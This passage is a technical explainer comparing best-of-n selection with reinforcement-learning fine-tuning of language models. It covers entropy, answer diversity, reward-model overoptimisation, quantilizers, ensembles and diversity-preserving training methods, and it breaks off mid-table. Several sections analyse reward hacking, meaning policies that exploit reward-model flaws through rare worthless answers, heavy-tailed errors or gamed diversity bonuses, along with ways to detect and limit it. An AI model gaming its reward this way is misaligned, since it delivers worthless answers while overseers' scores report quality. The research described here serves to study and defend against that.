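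A real picker also scores below pass@k. For 76% of prompts, at least one of sixteen images from the original model was correct, but the automatic picker chose a correct one for only 59%. Text models have the same problem when there is no reliable way to tell which answer is right, so a reference model's better pass@256 is of little use in those cases.

### Why total entropy is a poor guide

Developers often watch token entropy during training for signs that exploration is failing. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, argue that total entropy is a poor indicator of performance. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with six methods of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model answered 71% of a standard set of mathematics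 problems correctly. The method with the highest single-answer accuracy on that set, 77.2%, scored lower than two others at pass@64. They ran each method only once per model size, so small differences in ranking could be due to chance.

The reason is that sequence entropy adds up several kinds of uncertainty. When a check labels every answer right or wrong,

entropy of answers = entropy of right versus wrong + P(right) × entropy among right answers + P(wrong) × entropy among wrong answers.

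In the following invented example, each answer corresponds to one method or one mistake. All the methods are equally likely, and so are all the mistakes.

| | Share right | Correct methods | Different mistakes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 4 | 64 | 3.47 |
| Training removes mistakes | 95% | 4 | 64 | 1.72 |
| Training removes correct methods | 50% | 1 | 64 | 2.77 |

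The harmless change halves the total entropy while the harmful one lowers it by only a fifth, so someone tracking it would worry about the wrong run.

Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed answers than in correct ones at all 12 endpoints they compared, so part of the usual fall in entropy may reflect fewer failures. When they grouped correct solutions by method, they found that every trained model with enough data had lost some variety. Models that kept more of it tended to do better with many attempts, though the researchers call this link exploratory.

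*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that becoming more certain helps the model on easy problems, and that entropy needs preserving only on problems at the edge of its ability. A single entropy target for the whole run can't do both, so keeping total entropy high is a crude remedy.

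## How does the difference affect reward hacking?

Reward hacking means gaining reward through flaws in the reward model, without the quality the score is supposed to measure. Selection and training can both cause it, because both favour whatever the reward model scores highest. They differ in how much they can amplify a flawed answer that the reference model rarely gives.

### The limit on rare flaws

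Suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless answer with probability p, and the reward model mistakenly scores it above everything else. Best-of-n returns this answer whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, never more than np. With p = 0.0001 and n = 100, the user receives the worthless answer about 1% of the time. Now suppose the model is instead fine-tuned to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, and the worthless answer scores 1 point above the rest, which all score the same. At the training optimum, the odds of the worthless answer are e^(1/β) times what they were in the reference model. With p = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the user receives it about 69% of the time.

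| Reference model | Best-of-16 | Best-of-10,000 | Training optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 63% | 99.998% |

With 10,000 candidates, np equals 1 and the limit no longer rules anything out. The training optimum, as explained earlier, has no such limit.

The limit protects only against rare flaws. A flaw as common as the bulleted lists in the earlier 5% example would reach users more than half the time under best-of-16. Even with a rare flaw, a large service using best-of-16 would deliver about 1,600 worthless answers per million requests.

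Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar limit for AI agents in general, in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person might do. It ranks those actions by the imperfect objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm can grow by at most the same factor.

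With q = 1/16, a quantilizer has the same limit as best-of-16. Drawing 1,600 answers and returning a random one of the top 100 would approximate it. This would still return the worthless answer only 0.16% of the time, whereas best-of-1,600 would return it 15% of the time. The average rank would be slightly better than with best-of-16, at the 97th percentile instead of the 94th. A quantilizer can search more answers without raising the limit on how much selection increases an answer's probability, whereas in best-of-n both depend on n.

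### Measuring overoptimisation

Nobody can list a reward model's flaws in advance, so researchers measure their combined effect by optimising against the model increasingly hard and checking the true quality along the way. Because human ratings at every step would be expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised a version of GPT-3 against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

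Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Optimising a learned reward past the point where true quality peaks is called overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold scores fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β for each method and reward model; this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets the early gains and β sets how fast the reward model's flaws outweigh them. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates, and falls back to its starting level at 16 nats. The same constants in the reinforcement-learning formula would put the peak at about 400 nats, because log d grows much more slowly than d. The fitted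 constants differ between the methods, so this example illustrates only the shapes of the curves.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

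One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy chose the right answer, a sponge. With 100 to 1,000, it chose a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. With 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. So the gold model is also flawed, and its score only approximates what people want.

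### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model in KL divergence than best-of-n did for similar gains, and its later decline also came at larger distances. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with log n, whereas that of PPO without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that PPO can safely go further, or that it hacks more at every stage. For example, a policy can move by losing variety. Suppose an answer has ten places where the original model is equally likely to use either of two equally good synonyms, and the trained policy always picks the same one. That adds 6.9 nats, as much as best-of-2,800,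 without changing the quality. Part of PPO's extra KL divergence may have come from lost variety that didn't affect reward, but the experiments didn't measure diversity, so this is a guess.

The methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, which is a better common scale. For a given proxy score, PPO at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

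A KL penalty didn't improve PPO's gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop diverging earlier, as ending the run sooner would have. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism that KL penalties and early stopping limit the total gain without distinguishing legitimate reward from reward gained by hacking.

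### When does the true score fall?

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain a decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then

expected true quality = proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise),

with both measured from their averages. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. The gains are smaller than they look, but they never reverse.

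In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxy rewards whose error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. They proved that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, yet be no better than that model.

A policy can hack the reward by very occasionally producing an answer whose reward has an extreme error. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. A policy that raises this to once in a thousand gains at least 1 point of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. Because it still gives ordinary answers 99.9% of the time, the problem would not be visible in either its KL divergence or its diversity.

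Heavy-tailed errors can make selection fail too. Kwa and colleagues also studied a rule that accepts only answers above a threshold score. When the errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns the average quality of accepted answers to that of unselected ones, because nearly every extreme score is due to error. Best-of-n with a very large n should behave similarly. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty or raising the threshold keeps improving the results.

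The two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have required over 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. They therefore attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues saw to errors that depend on an answer's quality. In one of their examples, a reward model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but erratic about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that were overrated by chance, and strong optimisation selects those.

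Reward hacking also occurs because the policy can start producing text unlike the reward model's training data. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial features dominate the score on such text. Reinforcement learning can shift the whole output distribution toward it, whereas best-of-n can only select the occasional samples of it that the reference model already produces.

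### Hacking by selection

Best-of-n overoptimises with far fewer than 10,000 candidates when the reward model is poor. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on preferences from human crowdworkers, from a varied pool of simulated annotators with 25% of the labels flipped, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. With the human and the noisy simulated preferences, the win rates of both PPO and best-of-n rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that the decline for best-of-n with 25% label noise began above n = 16.

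With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, neither method overoptimised. Those labels were much more consistent than human ones, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model easier to exploit. Overoptimisation doesn't require noisy labels, though, since it also occurred with Gao's noise-free ones. Under the consistent GPT-4 labels, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, but human judges preferred the PPO model, which beat a common baseline 55% of the time, compared with 51% for best-of-1,024.

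*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* explains the decline as a winner's curse, as in an auction where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. With more candidates, the highest score is more likely to be the result of an error. The paper proves that as n grows, average true quality must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so a decline isn't certain for every reward model.

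The best n depends on how often flawed answers occur. Suppose, for example, that an answer's true quality equals its percentile in the reward model's ranking, except that the answers at the very top are worthless.

| Worthless share | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Top 5% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

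The best n is about 1/√p, which is 100 in the first row and 4 in the second. In the second row, best-of-16 is worse than no selection. A developer who knew the true quality of a sample of answers could find the best n directly with the paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, which can also tune soft best-of-n. In one test, where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 candidates upwards.

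Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a general two-term bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows as √(n × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers. This term arises because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the average squared error on the selected answers is at most n × ε².

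This is a worst case, and actual results varied with the reward model. For each problem in the GSM8K mathematics set, Huang and colleagues used four learned reward models to choose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. They measured true quality by whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
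|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, accuracy first rose with n and then fell below its starting point. With the two strongest, accuracy stayed well above its starting point even with thousands of candidates. The risk of using a large n therefore depends on the reward model and the task, and n = 16 is not a universal threshold.

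The last column shows their alternative, which discards candidates below a threshold score and accepts the others with a probability that rises linearly with the score. With scores between 0 and 1 and a regularisation weight of 0.05, its target distribution makes no answer more than 21 times as likely as before. As with a quantilizer, this limit stays the same however many candidates the method examines. Its advantage was clear only with the weakest reward model, and the researchers had chosen the best regularisation weight for each case.

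### Safer scoring and its cost in variety

Another defence is to score each answer with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

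Suppose three reward models give an ordinary answer scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and a flawed one 3.0, 0.4 and 0.5. Selecting by average score favors the flawed answer, 1.3 to 1.0, because a single model overrated it, while selecting by lowest score favors the ordinary answer, 0.9 to 0.4.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalising disagreement between them prevented overoptimisation, even with 25% label noise. Taking the plain average failed when the labels were noisy. For PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also reduced performance considerably.

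Coste and colleagues don't establish why an ensemble protected best-of-n from reward hacking more easily than PPO. One plausible reason is that best-of-n chooses among the reference model's own answers, on which the five reward models tend to make different mistakes, while PPO can train the model to produce text that all five overrate. Under either method, an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

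Regularised best-of-n, which Jinnai and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score before choosing. Ichihara and colleagues describe two versions. The first uses the KL divergence between always giving this answer and the reference model. For a single answer, that is just its surprise, so the rule becomes

choose the answer with the highest reward + β × log π_ref(answer).

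The second penalises a candidate for its average embedding distance from all the candidates, so it favours answers that resemble the rest of the batch.

Both versions penalise outliers, which is sensible if high-scoring outliers tend to be errors, but original answers are outliers too. Suppose one candidate scores 1.4 with a surprise of 120 nats, and another scores 1.0 with 100 nats. At β = 0.03, the penalised scores are −2.2 and −2.0, so the rule selects the second, more predictable answer whether the first is an exploit or an original idea. The rule has the same form as the typicality bias in human ratings. Regularised selection may therefore reduce diversity along with hacking. This follows from the formula, but the size of the loss in practice would have to be measured.

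Ichihara and colleagues also propose a version of best-of-n that draws an answer at random from the distribution that best balances expected reward against KL divergence. They show that it maximises the worst-case reward over a limited set of possible errors in the reward model. Because it doesn't always take the top candidate, it should also keep more variety. In their experiments, a simpler rule based on sentence length did as well as or better than the earlier regularised methods.

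### Is low diversity a cause of hacking?

A policy that hacks its reward often writes nearly the same thing every time. Strong optimisation can produce both the hacking and the loss of diversity, so finding them together does not show that either caused the other.

In the earlier example, the fully trained model gives one worthless answer 99.998% of the time. If it instead alternated evenly among fifty worthless answers that all fooled the reward model equally well, its entropy would rise from almost zero to 3.9 nats, but users would be no better off. The average harm depends on how often the model's answers are flawed, not on how much they differ. Repetition does make failures affect everyone at once, but it also makes them easier to notice than fifty separate exploits.

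Low diversity matters more for recovery. If the developer corrects the flaw in the reward model, best-of-n improves with the next request, because the good answers are still among the candidates. The trained policy produces anything other than the exploit only about once in 49,000 answers. With GRPO groups of eight, only about one group in 6,000 would contain an alternative to reinforce, so the developer would do better to return to an earlier checkpoint. Sampling at a higher temperature may not solve the problem, because in reasoning tasks, doing so during training only delays the fall in entropy, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

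Narrowing could also weaken the usual fix, in which developers collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. The estimate assumes that each round works as well as the first, but if the policy's answers have become almost identical, comparing them provides little information for training the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not test this effect in their experiments.

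More diversity can also make reward hacking worse. A training run that settles early on an honest answer may never sample an exploit. Broader sampling makes finding one more likely, and training can then make that exploit common. Kirk and colleagues' main PPO run sampled about 64,000 summaries. If one sample in 10,000 had contained a certain exploit, the run would have sampled it about six times. A single use of best-of-16 would have had a 0.16% chance of sampling it.

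Models can also hack a reward for diversity. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a diversity bonus to a verifiable reward. On hard problems, a model can get the bonus much more easily than it can find a correct answer, so it might learn to vary its answers without solving the problem. The researchers cap the bonus and give it only for correct answers, and they report that this limited reward hacking. With a learned reward, there is no equally reliable way to decide which answers should get the bonus.

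The arguments so far rest on examples and formulas, and the available measurements test them only indirectly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO and best-of-n had broadly similar gold scores at equal proxy scores, and PPO's peak gold score was higher. If PPO also lost much more diversity than best-of-n in those experiments, as it did in Kirk and colleagues', that would be evidence against the idea that narrowing by itself makes hacking much worse. But Gao and colleagues didn't measure diversity, and the two studies used different models.

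Dubois and colleagues came closer to testing an intervention. One of the methods they tried, Quark, repeatedly trains on the highest-scoring samples and includes a term that increases entropy. They found that the term brought no benefit and that even small amounts of it badly damaged fluency. The term is a crude remedy because raising token entropy isn't the same as preserving different good answers, so this result isn't evidence against diversity itself.

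Total entropy is also an unreliable warning sign of hacking, because it can stay high while a policy earns its reward from varied nonsense. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement-learning failures, lists entropy collapse and reward hacking by repetition separately. In its description of entropy collapse, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, the rewards within a batch become nearly equal, and the outputs become identical. Its entry for reward hacking by repetition describes flat or rising reward, growing KL divergence and text that turns to nonsense. The guide also recommends different first fixes, such as a looser upper clipping limit for entropy collapse and a stronger KL penalty for hacking.

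The usual training charts can't rule out reward hacking either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward can rise and the KL divergence can stay within its limit while true quality declines, so only a separate quality check reveals the problem. Diversity measures could help decide when to run that check. A phrase or format that suddenly starts appearing in answers to unrelated prompts is probably a more specific sign of reward hacking than a fall in total entropy, because few features improve every kind of answer.

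A gold-model experiment could test the causal claim directly. Researchers would train several policies against the same proxy, with and without a method that preserves diversity, and compare their gold scores at equal proxy scores. If narrowing causes hacking, the narrower policies should have lower gold scores; if strong optimisation causes both, the scores should be about the same. Recording when each run first samples a known exploit would also show whether the more varied policies find it sooner.

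## Can a trained model keep the diversity that selection keeps?

Best-of-n draws n samples for every answer, so a developer with many users would rather do the extra sampling once, during training, to get a model whose first answer follows the same distribution as the best of n samples. A model that matched this distribution exactly would give answers just as varied as best-of-n's. Some methods try to match it by training on selected samples, while others keep reinforcement learning and change its reward or its updates to preserve more variety.

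### Learning to imitate the winner

The simplest method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains the model on the best of n sampled answers to each prompt. This minimises KL(best-of-n ‖ policy), so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the policy would match the best-of-n distribution. Gui and colleagues tried it with n = 8 on Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model both to rank the answers and to judge the results. The trained model was only marginally better than the reference model.

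Their own method, BoNBoN, also learns from the losers. Best-of-n changes the log-probability of a rare answer by log n + (n − 1) log F, where F is the answer's percentile among reference samples. Compared with the reference model, best-of-n therefore widens the gap in log-probability between the best and the worst of n samples by a known average amount:

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8 this gap is 18.2 nats, whatever the prompt or the scale of the scores. BoNBoN trains the model towards this gap, so the developer has no penalty weight to tune. Used alone, this objective lets the model widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. To prevent this, BoNBoN also trains the model to imitate the best answer.

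In the dialogue task, a BoNBoN model won about 85% of comparisons with the reference model, close to the 89% that exact best-of-8 would win. Standard preference-training methods (DPO and its variant IPO) could reach similar win rates, but with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average answer length.

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimises the KL divergence in both directions at once. The forward part trains the model to imitate best-of-n samples. The reverse part is a policy-gradient update whose reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile, with the percentile estimated from a few samples. They warn that the reverse direction alone can cause entropy to collapse, and that the forward direction alone can spread probability too widely. They note that *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* uses only the reverse direction.

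On a summarisation task with a learned reward model and n = 8, training on an equal mix of the forward and reverse divergences kept both low and raised the answers' percentiles about as much as training on the reverse divergence alone. The forward divergence becomes large when the policy stops giving answers that best-of-8 would give, so a low value is indirect evidence that the trained model kept much of best-of-8's variety. Sessa and colleagues evaluate BOND by reward and KL divergence, and Gui and colleagues evaluate BoNBoN by win rate, KL divergence and length. None of these directly measures how varied the trained models' answers are.

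### What repeated rounds do

A developer can use the trained model as the starting point for another round of selection. One ideal round of best-of-n changes each answer's percentile from F to F^n, and a second raises that to the nth power, giving F^(n²). After k rounds the percentile is F^(n^k), so k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-(n^k). For example, four rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to best-of-4,096 but need only 32 generations per training prompt.

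The table shows how this affects the earlier five-answer example and a worthless answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries but the reward model scores highest.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent n | Largest KL from reference (nats) | Entropy, five-answer example (nats) | Chance of the worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
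| 3 | 512 | 5.24 | <0.01 | 5% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 7.32 | <0.01 | 34% |

After one round of training, the model keeps best-of-8's variety and its limit on rare flaws. By the fourth round, both are largely gone, even though each round perfectly copies a mild selection step.

J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, repeatedly imitates best-of-2 from a slowly moving average of its own past weights, which takes three generations per prompt. On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Sessa and colleagues found that reward kept rising while KL divergence from the starting model grew linearly. This roughly matches the theory, in which each ideal doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats. J-BOND also reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty weights. They count it as an advantage that nobody has to choose n in advance, but this means that the length of training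 sets n, so a long run trains the model toward a very narrow distribution.

The loss of diversity compounds in the same way over repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and sampling noise adds to it. Two results from earlier sections fit this account. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with a verifiable reward, learning only from tokens with non-negative advantages left slightly less entropy than standard GRPO. Llama 2's chat model, which was trained with learned rewards, became worse at writing rhyming poems after a round of rejection sampling, before Meta had used PPO.

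Developers can stop the compounding by drawing all the training samples from the original reference model, but the trained model can then be no better than best-of-n with the largest n they can run.

### Rewards that favour rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues, who argue that the usual objective has a narrow optimum, propose a different target. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), sets a threshold for a good score. Among the sampled answers above it, MARA picks as an anchor the one that is most probable under the reference model. Each good answer then receives the following reward in place of its own score:

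r(anchor) + β × [log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(answer)].

A good answer that is rarer than the anchor gets a slightly higher reward. In the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, this reward cancels the answer's reference probability, so all good answers are equally likely at the new optimum.

In the rainbow example, suppose the threshold is 1.0 and β is 0.05. Red is the anchor, and blue's reward falls from 1.2 to 1.014. The optimal policy answers red 48% of the time, blue 48% and green 3%. Under the original reward, the optimal policy would answer blue about 41 times as often as red.

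MARA needs almost no extra computation, because the KL penalty already uses the reference probabilities. But it ignores all differences in quality above the threshold. It also offers little protection against reward hacking, because a flawed answer that passes the threshold becomes as likely as the anchor, however rare it was before. Best-of-16 could make that answer at most 16 times as likely as before.

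When the task was to write either 1 or 2, ordinary training collapsed in all but one run, but many MARA runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often. Another test used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on creative questions. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the answers as a check.

| | Training reward | Second reward model | N-gram diversity (EAD) | Embedding distance | Functionally distinct answers |
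|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA earned about as much training reward as RLOO and scored higher on the second reward model. Its wording was more varied, and the reversed version gave more functionally distinct answers than RLOO by about two standard errors. But embedding distance fell by 12% to 15% under all four methods, so by that measure MARA recovered none of the lost variety in meaning.

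A test on drug design had a similar result. On one task, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59. The extra molecules seem to be mostly variations on existing structures.

### Rewarding diversity directly

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a method that, unlike MARA, measures how different two answers are. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with an instruction such as "You are role 3" in which only the number changes. A learned reward model scores the quality of each answer. An answer that passes a quality threshold also earns a bonus for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. Using the most similar answer prevents five near-copies from earning a bonus just because the sixth answer is different.

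The threshold depends on the scores of five answers that the original model wrote to the same prompt:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

For example, if the lowest score were 2, the average 4 and the highest 5, the threshold would be 2.5 for α = 0.5 and 3 for α = 1. An answer well below the original model's average could therefore still earn the bonus. The threshold mainly excludes nonsense, so a separate reward is needed to raise quality beyond that.

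The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. Diversity is averaged over two sets of creative and open-ended prompts and two scientific ideation tasks, and accuracy over seven general tests. DARLING and DivPO are earlier methods. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, while DivPO trains the model to prefer rare good answers to common poor ones.

| | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Learned classifier of difference | Accuracy |
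|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.164 | 2.01 | 0.427 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.312 | 3.12 | 0.477 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 2.79 | 0.453 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 3.90 | 0.482 | 73.2% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that training against a learned reward can increase variety in meaning without reducing quality. The size of the increase is less certain. The gain was largest on embedding distance (155%), but MoDA's training reward is itself an embedding distance. On the measure least like that reward, a classifier that judges whether one answer entails another, the gain was 13%, and MoDA was hardly better than DARLING.

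The results also varied between tasks. On one of the ideation tasks, writing the title and abstract of a future paper, embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. On NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended prompts, embedding distance with reasoning switched on rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

Diversity rewards are easy to exploit. In tests with parts of the method removed, a version trained only for diversity was the most varied, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the numbered roles. Switching between languages increases embedding distance, so MoDA penalises it, along with excessive length and odd formatting. Users have to supply the role numbers to get the variety. Otherwise the model behaves like an ordinary assistant, which is convenient for questions with one right answer.

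### Keeping more of the correct answers

The remaining methods have been tested only with verifiable rewards. α-DPG, from Kruszewski and colleagues, trains towards the reference model with its wrong answers removed, and its setting α determines which kind of error costs more. Values near 1 resemble ordinary reinforcement learning, and values near 0 penalise the policy for dropping correct answers. Each answer's reward is

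(target probability / policy probability)^(1 − α) − 1,

up to a maximum of 10. A wrong answer has a target probability of zero and so earns −1. Suppose the target gives each of two correct proofs half the time, but the policy has drifted to 90% and 10%. With α = 0.5, the overused proof earns −0.25 and the neglected one +1.24, so training moves back towards an even split. With α = 0.999, both rewards are within 0.002 of zero, and training does little more than separate right answers from wrong ones.

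In the Lean experiment, each model made 256 attempts at each of 200 held-out theorems. A theorem counts as "easy" for a model if the model proves it in at least 80% of its attempts.

| Training | Theorems that became easy | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 81 | 3 | 24 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 68 | 6 | 16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 26 | 7 | 3 |

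GRPO made more theorems easy than any other method, but it could no longer prove 24 that the reference model could. With α = 0.25, the model failed on only three such theorems and had the highest pass@256 of all the methods. It also beat the reference model at every number of attempts.

The ordinary KL penalty preserved nearly as much diversity as α = 0.25 did. A penalty failed to protect diversity in Kirk and colleagues' sweep and Yue and colleagues' test, but those experiments used different tasks and rewards. A strong penalty may therefore be worth trying before a new algorithm.

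Kruszewski and colleagues also examined which existing lemmas the proofs used, which reflects variety of method more closely than token entropy does. Models that used a wider range of lemmas tended to have a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. But the range includes lemmas from all 256 attempts, so some of it may come from failed proofs.

α-DPG costs little extra, because it estimates the target from the answers it has already sampled. It is unstable at low α without the cap on rewards, and the evidence comes from a single task and a single model.

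A related method, from *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds a term to GRPO that gives each answer in a group a target share that rises with its reward, and trains the policy's shares to match. On hard optimisation problems, such as planning short routes, this raised average solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% of a strong reference solution. The gain suggests better exploration, but solution quality doesn't measure variety.

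The method's effect may also be limited because it calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, to avoid favouring short answers. Two 200-token answers with averages of −0.3 and −0.5 then have shares of 55% and 45%, so the new term would treat them as almost balanced, although the policy is e⁴⁰ times as likely to write the first.

### Holding up token entropy

Some methods act on entropy during training. Cui and colleagues, who derived the covariance rule, restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, since these do most to lower entropy. REPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, changes the advantage of each token instead:

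new advantage = advantage − β × (log π(token) − average log π).

In the rainbow example with β = 0.1, the correction raises the advantage of violet, the rarest answer, from −0.40 to −0.30 and lowers that of red, the most common, from 0 to −0.04. Violet is also the worst answer, so the correction protects rare answers regardless of their quality. A refined version scales the correction by the size of the advantage, which reinforces rare correct answers more and penalizes rare wrong ones less. In both versions, a controller strengthens the correction when entropy falls below its starting level, weakens it when entropy rises above that level, and can reverse it. REPO needs only the log-probability of the sampled token, so it uses no extra memory.

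ADAPO, from the same researchers, controls the clipping limits in a similar way. The upper limit starts at 28% and moves between 20% and 32% as entropy changes.

The researchers tested REPO and ADAPO on Qwen3 models, using competition mathematics and AppWorld, a set of tasks in which the model operates simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Those trained with REPO and ADAPO kept theirs steady and scored higher than models trained with the methods that REPO and ADAPO modify. Preserving entropy also helped when the researchers trained a model on one task and then the other. The model first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while the one first trained with REPO could still explore.

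However, RLOO with fresh samples for every update and more precise arithmetic reached the highest AppWorld scores without explicit control, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one. This setup is slower because generation and training have to wait for each other.

All these methods are tuned to token entropy, not to variety of meaning. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more selective correction. It reduces the weight of answers the model was already likely to write, and it replaces GRPO's ratio of new to old token probability, p, with the ratio of new to old p(1 − p), a quantity that is largest when p is 50%. If a token's probability rises from 90% to 95%, GRPO's ratio is 1.06 and ReCo's is 0.53, so training puts less weight on choices the model has nearly settled.

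The following figures are averages of pass@64 over five mathematics tests:

| | Reference model | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
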